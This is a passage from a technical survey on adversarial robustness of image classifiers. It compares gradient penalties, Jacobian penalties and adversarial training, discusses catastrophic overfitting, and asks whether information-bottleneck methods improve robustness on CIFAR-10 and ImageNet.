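The dual norm of the input gradient is the easiest of the four candidate penalties to compute, because it needs only derivatives at the clean input. If penalising it had the same effect as adversarial training, there would be no need to search for worst-case perturbations. But the theory equates the two only as the perturbation radius shrinks to zero, and researchers usually train image classifiers at maximum-norm radii such as 4/255 or 8/255. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude from their experiments that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect, while Roth and colleagues argue that gradient penalties don't protect well enough against multi-step attacks.

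### Loss curvature and network curvature

Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, and in a deep network the logits are curved functions of the input. Either kind of curvature can make the first-order estimate ε‖g‖∗ wrong.

For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1), the only curvature comes from the loss. At radius 0.5, the worst perturbation of the input (1, 1) lowers the margin from 1 to −0.5 and raises the loss from 0.3133 to 0.9741. The first-order estimate is 0.7167, which misses 39% of the increase, compared with 10% at radius 0.1. A larger penalty coefficient would help, but the coefficient needed differs by input. It would have to be 1.64 times as large for this input, 2.29 times for the confidently classified (3, 1) and only 1.02 times for the misclassified (−1, 1).

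Training can correct for loss curvature without searching for the worst-case perturbation. If the margin of a two-class network is linear on the perturbation ball, the exact formula for the worst-case loss of a linear model applies at any radius, with the gradient of the margin in place of the weights. This formula requires only the margin and its gradient at the clean input.

Network curvature is harder to deal with. Suppose the margin at an image is 1 and stays there until every pixel has moved by 0.01 in the worst direction, then falls by 100 per unit of further movement. A ReLU that switches on at that distance would produce such a kink. At radius 8/255 the margin falls to −1.14 and the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.42. The gradient at the image is zero, so a gradient penalty there is also zero, whatever its coefficient. Training can detect the problem only by evaluating the network away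 from the clean image.

### Comparisons on CIFAR-10

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a small network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. They trained some with a penalty on the 1-norm or Euclidean norm of the gradient, some on clean and one-step adversarial examples, and some with 7-step PGD. Within each method, they varied the regularisation strength. They then attacked all the networks using PGD with a perturbation size of 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255).

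All these methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The curves for gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training also nearly coincided when plotted against regularisation strength, as the first-order theory predicts. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, regardless of how they were trained. These results are good evidence for the first-order account at small radii. But the attack radius was only about a sixth of 8/255, and an error that grows with the square of the radius would be about 40 times larger at 8/255.

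Finlay and Oberman tested larger radii. They trained a ResNeXt-34, a deeper ReLU network, with a penalty on the squared 1-norm of the gradient. For each of 1,000 test images, they ran four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Training method | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Training hours |
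|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-step adversarial, radius 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.8 |
| 7-step adversarial, radius 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 percentage points. That fits the gap at 8/255 between the stronger penalty and the network trained at 2/255, but the gap to the network trained at 8/255 is 12.7 points. Part of this larger gap reflects a different trade-off, since that network makes nearly twice as many errors on clean images. But the network trained at 2/255 has lower error than the stronger penalty in all three columns, so the penalty was worse even allowing for clean accuracy. The penalty's main advantage was that it halved the training time.

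They estimated the gradient from the loss at two points a short distance apart, and suggest that this also discourages curvature. It can do so only over that distance, which was 0.01 in Euclidean length. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, a step of that length changes each by 0.00018, about 1/170 of 8/255. Their estimate of the remaining linearisation error was also too low for some images. Their approximate guarantee implied that attacks at 8/255 would fool the network with the stronger penalty on at most 55.3% of images, but the attacks fooled it on 58.7%.

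### Penalties on the Jacobian

Roth and colleagues compared PGD training with their penalty on the operator norm of the Jacobian, which measures the largest logit change that a small input change can cause. They trained a seven-layer network and a much larger wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and set the penalty's coefficient so that clean accuracy matched that of adversarial training. They set the training radius to the smallest value at which attacks fooled an ordinarily trained network on almost every image. The two methods gave equally robust networks across a range of attack strengths, and training on mixtures of the two objectives made no difference.

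This supports their theorem at a radius large enough to matter in practice, but it provides little evidence about plain gradient penalties, because none of the training methods they list penalises the gradient of the loss. Their case against such penalties relies on the argument that one pass through the network finds the most damaging direction only roughly.

The penalty also has two versions. One uses the Jacobian at the clean image. The other, which Roth and colleagues found slightly more stable, finds the worst direction v at the clean image but then penalises

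$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

where f gives the logits. This evaluates the network at the edge of the ball, so it could detect the kink described earlier if v pointed towards it. To the extent that the results come from this version, they don't show that derivatives at the clean image are enough. Neither version saves computation, since both cost about as much as PGD training.

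### ImageNet and smooth activations

The strongest evidence for the plain gradient penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier that divides each picture into patches and relates them through attention, on ImageNet. Starting from a pretrained network, they minimised

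$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the pixel values, converts the radius to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. The penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the first-order equality prescribes, relative to the ordinary loss. The larger weight may make up for some of the increase that the linear estimate misses.

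The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attack is AutoAttack, which includes methods that work without gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results.

| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| 3-step adversarial, radius 4/255 | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

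The penalty recovered 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, using 63% of the computation. The gap in robust accuracy grew from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, roughly as a second-order error would, since that quadruples when the radius doubles. However, all the adversarial training was at 4/255, and training at the smaller radii might have widened the gaps there. Increasing the penalty's weight further raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Under a 100-step PGD attack at radii up to 32/255, the gap widened further but stayed below 10 points.

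Earlier gradient penalties had done much worse on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace this to the activation function. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs, which are smooth functions of similar shape, and trained each version with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training. Accuracies are again in per cent, with AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 4/255.

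| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% shows that training failed to minimise the objective. If the penalty had only flattened the loss at the training images and left it steep nearby, clean accuracy would have stayed high. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, and a small change in the weights usually leaves every slope unchanged. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights therefore omits the effect of the weights on which units are on. With a smooth activation, the slopes change gradually and the derivative includes this effect.

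The problem probably depends on the penalty's strength, because the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs trained without such a collapse. Even smooth networks needed an optimiser with adaptive step sizes and a low initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training.

Robustness may depend on more than gradient size. In a separate experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer so that the gradients of its class scores lined up with the edges in each image. This objective constrains only the direction of the gradients, yet the network reached 35.02% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255. Training could still have shrunk the gradients as a side effect.

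### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training also tests the linear approximation, because it relies on a single step of size ε reaching the worst point in the ball. At large radii it can fail abruptly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD attack drops to almost zero, often within a single pass through the data, while accuracy against the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy.

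*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how strongly the answer depends on the perturbation radius. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Radius | Plain FGSM | Random start | Stronger noise | Different attack norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72 | 71.47 | 73.14 | 76.14 |
| 4/255 | 61.58 | 54.85 | 59.81 | 62.12 |
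| 8/255 | 0.00 | 35.77 | 41.65 | 42.43 |

Plain one-step training was competitive up to 4/255 and useless at 8/255, where its clean accuracy of 84.89% gave no sign of trouble.

For example, suppose that the loss along the attack direction starts at 0.1 with a slope of 200, peaks at 1.67 halfway to the edge of the ball, and returns to 0.1 at the edge, 8/255 from the start. One-step training evaluates the loss only at the edge, where the attack appears to have had no effect. An attack with shorter steps finds the peak. If the loss were linear, a low value at the edge would guarantee low values along the whole path.

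A penalty on the true gradient would detect this peak, because the slope at the clean image is 200 and the first-order penalty would be 6.3. It would not detect a loss that is flat at the image and steep further out, which one-step training may detect. So the two methods have different weaknesses, even though they agree to first order. This difference may be why Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could omit the random starts that one-step training needs.

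Teymourian and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that had collapsed after training at 8/255. Its accuracy against one-step attacks was low at a radius of 2/255 but high at 6/255. They call this *epsilon overfitting* because the network withstands only certain step sizes.

Another symptom is the appearance of *abnormal adversarial examples*, training images whose loss falls after the one-step attack that is meant to raise it. If the loss were linear, the attack would raise it by ε‖g‖₁, so the first-order estimate gets the sign of the change wrong for these images. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a few of them appear before the collapse, and penalising how the loss changes at such examples prevents the collapse.

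Researchers agree less on why training produces such a loss surface. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to the restricted directions of one-step attacks, which the network learns to recognise much like a planted trigger. In its experiments, ordinary ℓ2 regularisation did not prevent the collapse, and weight clipping helped inconsistently. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drifting weights. Both explanations are compatible with the failure of linearity, which describes the resulting loss surface but not how training produces it.

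### Keeping the loss close to linear

Finlay and Oberman's guarantee contains both the gradient norm and the linearisation error ω(ε), but a gradient penalty targets only the norm. Several groups have therefore added a term for the error, or used one in place of the gradient penalty. Curvature penalties limit how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. Local-linearity penalties limit the difference between the true loss and its linear estimate at perturbed inputs. Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, encourages gradients at different points of the ball to have similar directions.

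Alignment doesn't measure every departure from linearity. In the two-class linear example, the gradient lies along the weights, so alignment is perfect at radius 0.5 even though the first-order estimate misses 39% of the increase in loss. With two classes, then, alignment depends on the curvature of the network but not that of the loss function. This makes it well suited to preventing catastrophic overfitting, but a gradient penalty combined with it could still underestimate the adversarial loss.

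Teymourian and colleagues use alignment as an early warning. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine of the angle between the gradient before the attack step and the gradient after it. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A step of size α in direction v changes the gradient by about αHv. The part of this change at right angles to g turns the gradient through an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖, and since 1 minus the cosine of a small angle is half its square,

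$$1-\text{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

One-step training already computes the first gradient, and the second requires only one extra layer in the backward pass that updates the weights. In one run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before one-step and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the attack's step size. Along the direction of the one-step attack, the loss starts with slope ‖g‖₁. Let v̄ be the slope after the step, as a fraction of the starting slope, averaged over recent batches. If the slope changes at a constant rate over a step of size α₀, it reaches zero at

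$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-\bar v}$$

In the example with the peak, the slope goes from 200 to −200, so v̄ = −1 and α* is half of α₀, which is where the peak lies. When the loss is nearly linear, v̄ is close to 1 and the formula gives a very long step, so the method caps it. It then picks each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*, so that the network can't adapt to one step size. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevents catastrophic overfitting with the same settings across datasets and architectures. Unlike the curvature penalties, SORA improves the search for perturbations without changing the training objective.

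Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, drop both the search and the input gradient. They start from the fact that a layer of ReLUs gives the same output as a simple matrix that depends on the layer's input z:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^\top)z,\qquad v=\frac{z-|z|}{\|z-|z|\|_2}$$

where |z| makes every entry positive. For z = (3, −4, −3), v is (0, −0.8, −0.6), and subtracting v(v·z) leaves (3, 0, 0). Substituting such a matrix for each layer of ReLUs splits the network into a part that is the same for every input and a part that depends on the input but responds to only a few directions. A network with L layers has at most L − 1 of them. Training penalises the network's response along these directions, which it can compute from the weights and the ordinary forward pass.

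With v held fixed, the matrix gives the right output for z but generally not for values near z, so the directions need experimental support. On MNIST, removing the part of each attack that lay in the chosen directions reduced the attacks' success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

The resulting networks matched 3-step PGD training up to a perturbation of 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. Above those sizes, PGD training was better. A typical MNIST image has a length of about 9, so 2% allows a Euclidean change of about 0.2. The maximum-norm radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used allows a Euclidean change of up to 8.4. Johnson and Rim chose small budgets because they hold that adversarial examples should be imperceptible, and they make no claims about other datasets. Their result adds to the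 evidence that local penalties work at small radii, but it doesn't show whether they work at 8/255.

### Does adversarial training make its own approximation true?

A possible reply in defence of the first-order view is that training itself changes how far from an input the linear approximation holds. Roth and colleagues measured how far the last hidden layer departed from its linear approximation as they moved the input away from a test image. The departure grew quickly in an ordinarily trained network, but in networks trained adversarially or with the operator-norm penalty it stayed small up to the training radius, even in the attack's direction. These networks also had fewer ReLUs switch on or off near the test images, although training made no such difference around random points far from the data.

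This makes the linear approximation more plausible at practical radii than it would be for an arbitrary network. But Roth and colleagues report the departure from linearity in absolute terms, and adversarial training also makes the hidden layer respond less to the input. If every response halved, the departure would halve too, but it would be just as large relative to the linear part. Even if the features were linear, the cross-entropy would still be curved.

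More importantly, two objectives can match on networks trained with one of them, while training with the other produces different networks. The reply therefore holds only if gradient penalties also keep networks close to linear. Finlay and Oberman report that their penalty reduces the estimated linearisation error, and the ImageNet results suggest that smooth networks stay close enough to linear at 4/255. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee linearity either. In one-step adversarial training, the loss starts close to linear but can become highly nonlinear within a few batches.

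### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing comparisons leave 8/255 poorly covered. Finlay and Oberman used ReLUs and tried only two coefficients, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained at 4/255. A decisive experiment would train the same smooth network at several radii, say 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, with three objectives. One is the plain gradient penalty and another is multi-step adversarial training. The third is the worst loss under linearised logits:

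$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x)+J(x)\,\delta,\;y\big)$$

where L_CE is the cross-entropy and J(x) is the Jacobian at the clean image. With many classes the maximum still requires a search, but the search never evaluates the network at a perturbed input. This objective accounts for loss curvature exactly and ignores network curvature.

Each method would need its own tuning, and the experiment should use AutoAttack to compare networks with equal clean accuracy. If the linearised objective matched adversarial training where the gradient penalty fell short, the gap would be due to loss curvature, and derivatives at the clean image would be enough to close it. If the linearised objective also fell short, and a local-linearity penalty closed the gap, the cause would be network curvature. The experiment should also record the gradient norm and the linearisation error on both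 training and test images, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms can fall on the training set while rising on the test set.

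## Does using less information make a network robust, or the reverse?

Mutual information does not depend on the distances between inputs, so without further assumptions it has no necessary connection with robustness. A network can keep a lot of information about its input and be robust, or keep almost none and be fragile.

### Two counterexamples

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, each more than 2ε away from all the others. A network gives each input a different output and returns that output everywhere within ε of the input. The output identifies the input, so it carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. No attack within that radius changes the output, so the output divergence is zero. If the label is a single bit, the other 9 bits are irrelevant to the task, but removing them would not lower the adversarial loss.

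Something similar is possible with real images. If every pixel in a set of MNIST digits is below 0.2 or above 0.8, a representation can round each pixel to black or white, and no attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.3 will alter the result. This representation keeps the whole black-and-white image, although the label needs only about 3.3 bits.

A network that uses very little information can also be extremely fragile. Suppose that one pixel is always 0.49 or 0.51, equally often, and the network outputs whether it exceeds 0.5. The output carries one bit. If this pixel always matches the label, the network is an ideal solution to the bottleneck problem, since it keeps everything about the label and nothing else. Yet changing the pixel by 0.02 flips the output on every input.

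### Smoothness and noise

For a linear encoder with noise, information and robustness do go together. Let the input be a single normally distributed number with variance v, and let z be ax plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Both the mutual information I and the worst divergence D within radius ε depend on the ratio a/σ. Eliminating that ratio gives

$$D=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2v}\big(e^{2I}-1\big)$$

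Lowering either quantity lowers the other. With v = 1 and ε = 0.1, a representation that carries one bit (0.693 nats) has a divergence of 0.015 nats.

With n independent inputs, each of variance v, the formula becomes an upper limit on D, so little information still implies a small divergence. The converse is much weaker, because a small divergence limits the response only in the most sensitive direction, and each of the other directions can carry just as much information. For 3,072 inputs, a divergence of 0.015 nats is compatible with anywhere from 0.693 to 2,129 nats of information.

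With a nonlinear encoder, a representation can carry little information and still not be robust, even with noise. Suppose the encoder replaces ax with a step that jumps from −h to h at x = 0. The representation never carries more than 0.693 nats, however large h is. But a tiny perturbation across the jump causes a divergence of 2h²/σ², which is 200 nats for h = 10 and σ = 1. The noise doesn't prevent this because the encoder can amplify a small difference until it exceeds the noise.

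Limiting the encoder's steepest slope relative to the noise would prevent this. Such a limit bounds both the adversarial divergence and the mutual information, as with the Gaussian encoder in the information view. Adding noise to the input works for any network, because processing a noisy input cannot make two input distributions easier to tell apart. If the noise has standard deviation η, no Euclidean perturbation of size ε can cause an output divergence above ε²/(2η²). Robustness follows from the smoothness or the noise, so there is no need to measure the information.

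### Bottleneck models under stronger attacks

Early experiments suggested that bottleneck training might produce robust networks. Fischer and Alemi reported in 2020 that such networks could outperform adversarially trained ones under PGD attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy. They used the conditional entropy bottleneck, which compares each input's representation with a reference for its class instead of one common reference. It therefore penalises only the information the representation keeps about the input beyond what the label provides.

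*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) tested this method and the older variational bottleneck with stronger attacks. Alemi, a co-author, had helped develop both methods.

On MNIST, the variational bottleneck greatly improved accuracy against the one-step FGSM attack. However, accuracy stayed above the 10% expected from guessing even at a radius of 0.5. At that radius, an attacker can turn every image grey, which should reduce any classifier to guessing, so FGSM was clearly missing the worst perturbations. Korshunova and colleagues then ran a 40-step PGD attack at radius 0.2, and accuracy fell to zero as they added random restarts. At radius 0.1, with enough restarts, the bottleneck networks looked less robust than an ordinary network.

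On CIFAR-10, a 20-step PGD attack with one start was so unreliable that some undefended networks scored higher than the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. A stronger ensemble of attacks, with several loss functions and restarts, reduced the accuracy of every undefended network to zero. The conditional bottleneck networks varied widely across random seeds, and the best one kept 15.8% accuracy.

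Korshunova and colleagues diagnosed gradient masking. The loss of the 15.8% network was flat over large regions around test images, so a gradient-based attack had little gradient to follow. They also point out that the bottleneck objective doesn't penalise errors on perturbed inputs, so training can put the decision boundary close to the data.

They call their results inconclusive on whether bottlenecks make a network any more robust than an ordinary one. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks with bottlenecks did significantly better than the ordinary ones under the strongest attack. But nobody had explained the variation between seeds, and part of the remaining accuracy could come from the attacks failing to find the worst perturbation.

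### Fragile features that predict well

To avoid the uncertainty about attacks, Korshunova and colleagues also studied a problem with two features. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature always has the same sign as the label and has a size between 0 and 10. The second has a size between 0 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. A network that compresses its input to one bit should use the sign of the first feature. That sign is also much harder to flip than the sign of the second.

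In practice, the variational bottleneck network used both features, so shifting the second one by 1 against the label could fool it. Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the training algorithm and the approximations in the objective.

Even a perfectly optimised bottleneck would keep the robust feature here only because it predicts the label better. They also tried a problem by Tsipras and colleagues in which the fragile features together predict better. One robust feature equals the label with probability 0.95. Another 100 features have normal noise of variance 1 around a mean of 0.3 times the label, so shifting each by 0.6 against the label changes that mean to −0.3 times the label. Each of these features predicts the label weakly, but the sign of their sum matches it 99.87% of the time. The table compares one-bit rules for both problems, with a perturbation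 radius of 1 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

| Problem | Rule | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | Sign of first feature | 1 | 1 | 100% | 90% |
| Two features | Sign of second feature | 1 | 0.53 | 90% | 0% |
| 101 features | Robust feature | 1 | 0.71 | 95% | 95% |
| 101 features | Sign of the sum | 1 | 0.99 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

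All four rules keep exactly one bit about the input, so the penalty on input information is the same for each. Their ranking depends only on the label term, which favours the fragile rule in the second problem.

The trained bottleneck network was nevertheless more robust than a linear classifier in the second problem, but only when it sampled noisy representations at test time. This fits the argument that any protection comes from the noise. The problem is somewhat artificial, though, because a shift of 0.6 makes the 100 features look exactly like those of the other class, so one could say that the true label has changed.

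### Bottlenecks without adversarial training

The Hilbert-Schmidt bottleneck of Wang and colleagues replaces mutual information with a kernel measure of dependence. Trained without adversarial examples, their best CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 95.35% on clean images and 34.85% under 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. Wang and colleagues call the gain in robustness modest.

In their results, as the penalty on input dependence increased and the label term stayed fixed, accuracy under PGD first rose and then fell. At first, the last layer's dependence on the input fell from 43.5 to 6.1, and accuracy under PGD rose from 2.9% to 34.9%. A slightly stronger penalty reduced the dependence to 4.4, and accuracy under PGD fell to 8.4%. Dependence on the label hardly changed between these last two settings (8.30 and 8.21), and clean accuracy was still about 95%. Ordinary training had even lower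 input dependence, 3.5, and only 8.6% accuracy under attack.

So robustness did not rise steadily as dependence on the input fell. The sharp peak might also reflect how well the attack worked on each network. An ordinary network's accuracy usually drops to about 0% under a 20-step PGD attack at this radius, so the 8.6% suggests that the attack missed some adversarial examples.

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, apply a similar penalty only to the layers where it helps most, and remove the 5% of feature channels that depend least on the label. Without adversarial training, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack was 35.86% for a VGG16 network but only 5.37% for a ResNet-18. With the penalty alone, VGG16 reached 12.39%, so removing the channels contributed most of its gain. The large difference between architectures makes it hard to credit the result to compression in general. Xu, Perin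 and Picek say that bottleneck methods alone cannot match strong adversarial training.

### Bottlenecks added to adversarial training

Most later work therefore adds a bottleneck to adversarial training, which already makes the network robust. AutoAttack is the most reliable way to test whether the bottleneck makes it more robust.

In *InfoAT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe that inputs are easier to attack when they have high mutual information with their representations. They want less information about clean inputs but more about adversarial ones. Since they cannot compute the information for a single input, they substitute the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities. Their argument for this substitution has a gap. It assumes that the input fixes the prediction, so that the prediction's entropy given the input is zero, but this conditional entropy is the same softmax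 entropy that they use as the substitute. In practice, the method gives more weight to inputs on which the network is uncertain. These tend to lie near the decision boundary, so we should expect them to be easier to attack.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, by Kuang, Liu and colleagues, instead combines adversarial distillation from a robust teacher with a penalty on the squared distance between the teacher's and the student's features. The penalty represents the information that the student keeps beyond what the teacher's features contain. A student can bring it to zero by copying every detail of those features, so the penalty doesn't force compression in the usual sense.

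The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. RSLAD is an earlier method that also distils from a robust teacher.

| Reported in | Comparison method | Bottleneck method |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PGD training: 43.42 | PGD training with Hilbert-Schmidt bottleneck: 44.46 |
| Wang and colleagues | TRADES: 49.38 | TRADES with Hilbert-Schmidt bottleneck: 49.43 |
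| *InfoAT* | TRADES: 49.59 | InfoAT: 49.67 |
| Kuang and colleagues | TRADES: 49.58 | Conditional entropy bottleneck: 48.87 |
| Kuang and colleagues | TRADES: 49.58 | Hilbert-Schmidt bottleneck: 49.77 |
| Kuang and colleagues | RSLAD: 51.52 | Bottleneck distillation: 52.11 |

The conditional entropy bottleneck scores far higher here than in Korshunova and colleagues' tests. Its clean accuracy of 82.87% is typical of adversarially trained networks, so this version probably includes adversarial training, which would explain the difference.

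The gains over comparable methods are about one percentage point or less, though weaker attacks can make them look larger. InfoAT beat TRADES by 4 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.08 points under AutoAttack. The results for larger networks are a little better. On a WideResNet-28-10, adding the Hilbert-Schmidt bottleneck to TRADES improved it by 0.8 points.

Bottlenecks may be more useful late in training, when robust accuracy often declines. Kuang and colleagues' figures in the table come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its accuracy under attack on the test set. At the last checkpoint, TRADES had fallen to 47.02%, while the Hilbert-Schmidt bottleneck had 48.64% and InfoAT 49.67%. But Wang and colleagues found almost no advantage over TRADES at the last epoch on the same architecture.

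The most direct evidence about compression comes from Wang and colleagues, who removed one part of the bottleneck at a time. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages.

| Terms added to TRADES | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.66 | 52.71 |
| Penalty on input dependence | 80.19 | 45.33 |
| Reward for label dependence | 84.74 | 51.50 |
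| Both | 85.61 | 53.53 |

Penalising input dependence alone lowered robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Robustness improved slightly only when the label term preserved the useful information.

### Reconstructing images from robust representations

The opposite claim, that robust training makes a network use less information, has a different problem. Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that images can be approximately reconstructed from the representations of adversarially trained networks. The method starts with random noise and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent until its representation matches the original image's. According to Terzi and colleagues, this works even for images unlike the training data.

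Terzi and colleagues reply that a network can retain information that its classifier doesn't use. This distinction is sound, and a simple example shows it without their concept of effective information. A ResNet-50 represents an image with 2,048 numbers, and a ten-class linear classifier uses only ten weighted sums of them. Any detail that leaves those sums unchanged remains available for reconstruction but doesn't affect the prediction. The network with 1,024 distinct outputs is another example, since it is both perfectly robust and perfectly invertible.

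Reconstruction is also an imperfect test of how much information a representation contains, because it depends on how well gradient descent works. Terzi and colleagues reconstructed images from networks trained at different radii and got the best results at an intermediate radius. The images lost detail at larger radii, while at smaller ones reconstruction failed because the network was not smooth enough for gradient descent. In another test, adding noise to the weights once before gradient descent cut the number of steps from about 8,000 to 200 and gave much better images. So failure to reconstruct an image from an ordinary network doesn't prove that the information is gone.

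To visualise what the classifier uses, Terzi and colleagues add fresh weight noise at every step of the reconstruction and call the results *effective images*. These are helpful illustrations of their theory but weak evidence for it, because the amount of noise depends on a coefficient they choose, and a larger one would remove more detail from any network's images.

### Transfer to other tasks

If adversarially trained networks keep details that their original task doesn't need, those details might help with other tasks. Terzi and colleagues tested this by training networks on one dataset and then adapting them to another. In the simplest version, they retrained only the final linear classifier and the normalisation layer just before it. In the second, they also retrained the other normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each feature channel, and in the third, they retrained the whole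 network. The table gives accuracies in per cent for pairs of ResNet-50s, with the adversarially trained network first and the ordinary one second. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Dogs contains photographs of dog breeds.

| Source → target | Final classifier | All normalisation layers | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → MNIST | 88.11 / 64.17 | 98.25 / 98.04 | 99.24 / 99.23 |
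| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 58.34 / 36.67 | 91.52 / 90.88 | 96.51 / 96.62 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 74.47 / 80.18 | 85.67 / 87.80 | 94.82 / 95.20 |
| ImageNet → SVHN | 76.90 / 50.46 | 92.24 / 91.30 | 96.89 / 96.47 |
| ImageNet → Dogs | 66.25 / 88.39 | 65.96 / 78.73 | 76.22 / 83.34 |

When only the final classifier was retrained, the robust features were much better for distant tasks and worse for similar ones. The Dogs images come from ImageNet, so features specialised for ImageNet have an advantage there. The robust network's advantage grew with a measure of the distance between the source and target datasets.

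These results support the idea that robust representations are more general, but they don't show that the ordinary network had lost the information. Retraining its normalisation layers, with its other feature-extracting weights fixed, raised its SVHN accuracy from 36.67% to 90.88%. Its filters could evidently extract the digits, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use from the original last-layer features. The large gaps in the first column therefore mostly reflect differences in how accessible the information is.

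### The largest eigenvalue and the determinant

The experiments don't show whether adversarial training reduces the information the classifier uses. Terzi and colleagues' theory doesn't settle this either, because adversarial training lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, while effective information depends on half the logarithm of the determinant, which involves all the eigenvalues.

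When a network has many inputs, small rises in most eigenvalues can offset a large fall in the biggest ones. Suppose that the Fisher matrix for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 positive eigenvalues and training reduces the ten largest by a factor of 100. This lowers the effective information by 23 nats, but a rise of about 1.5% in each of the other 3,062 eigenvalues would cancel the reduction. The network would then be much less sensitive in its worst directions, even though its effective information would be unchanged.

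This would fit the reconstruction and transfer results quite well. A network that can no longer rely on a few very sensitive directions may spread its response over many others, and so represent more of the image. Testing this would require measuring all the eigenvalues before and after adversarial training, or at least the determinant on the directions to which the representation responds.

### Robustness without smaller slopes

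Terzi and colleagues' claim that a network can become robust without smaller input slopes rests on the growth of the weight noise with the training radius. The simplest case, a representation z with one coordinate and one weight, shows why this isn't enough. Let s be the slope of z with respect to the input, j its slope with respect to the weight, H the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, and c the coefficient that sets the noise level. The weight noise has variance of about c/H, so it adds noise of variance j²c/H to z, and the Fisher information is approximately

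$$F\approx\frac{s^2H}{c\,j^2}$$

If H falls from 100 to 1 while s and j stay the same, the Fisher information falls by a factor of 100. But the weight noise is added only for the analysis, and the network that an attacker faces has none. With s = 2, a perturbation of 0.1 moves z by 0.2 both before and after the change in H, so the change does not make the network more robust.

A network could still become more robust at the same slope if training moved the classes further apart in the representation. If the distance from z to the decision boundary doubled, an attacker would need a perturbation twice as large. The claim may therefore be true, but weight noise can't establish it. Establishing it would require measuring both the slopes and the distances to the boundary in the same networks.

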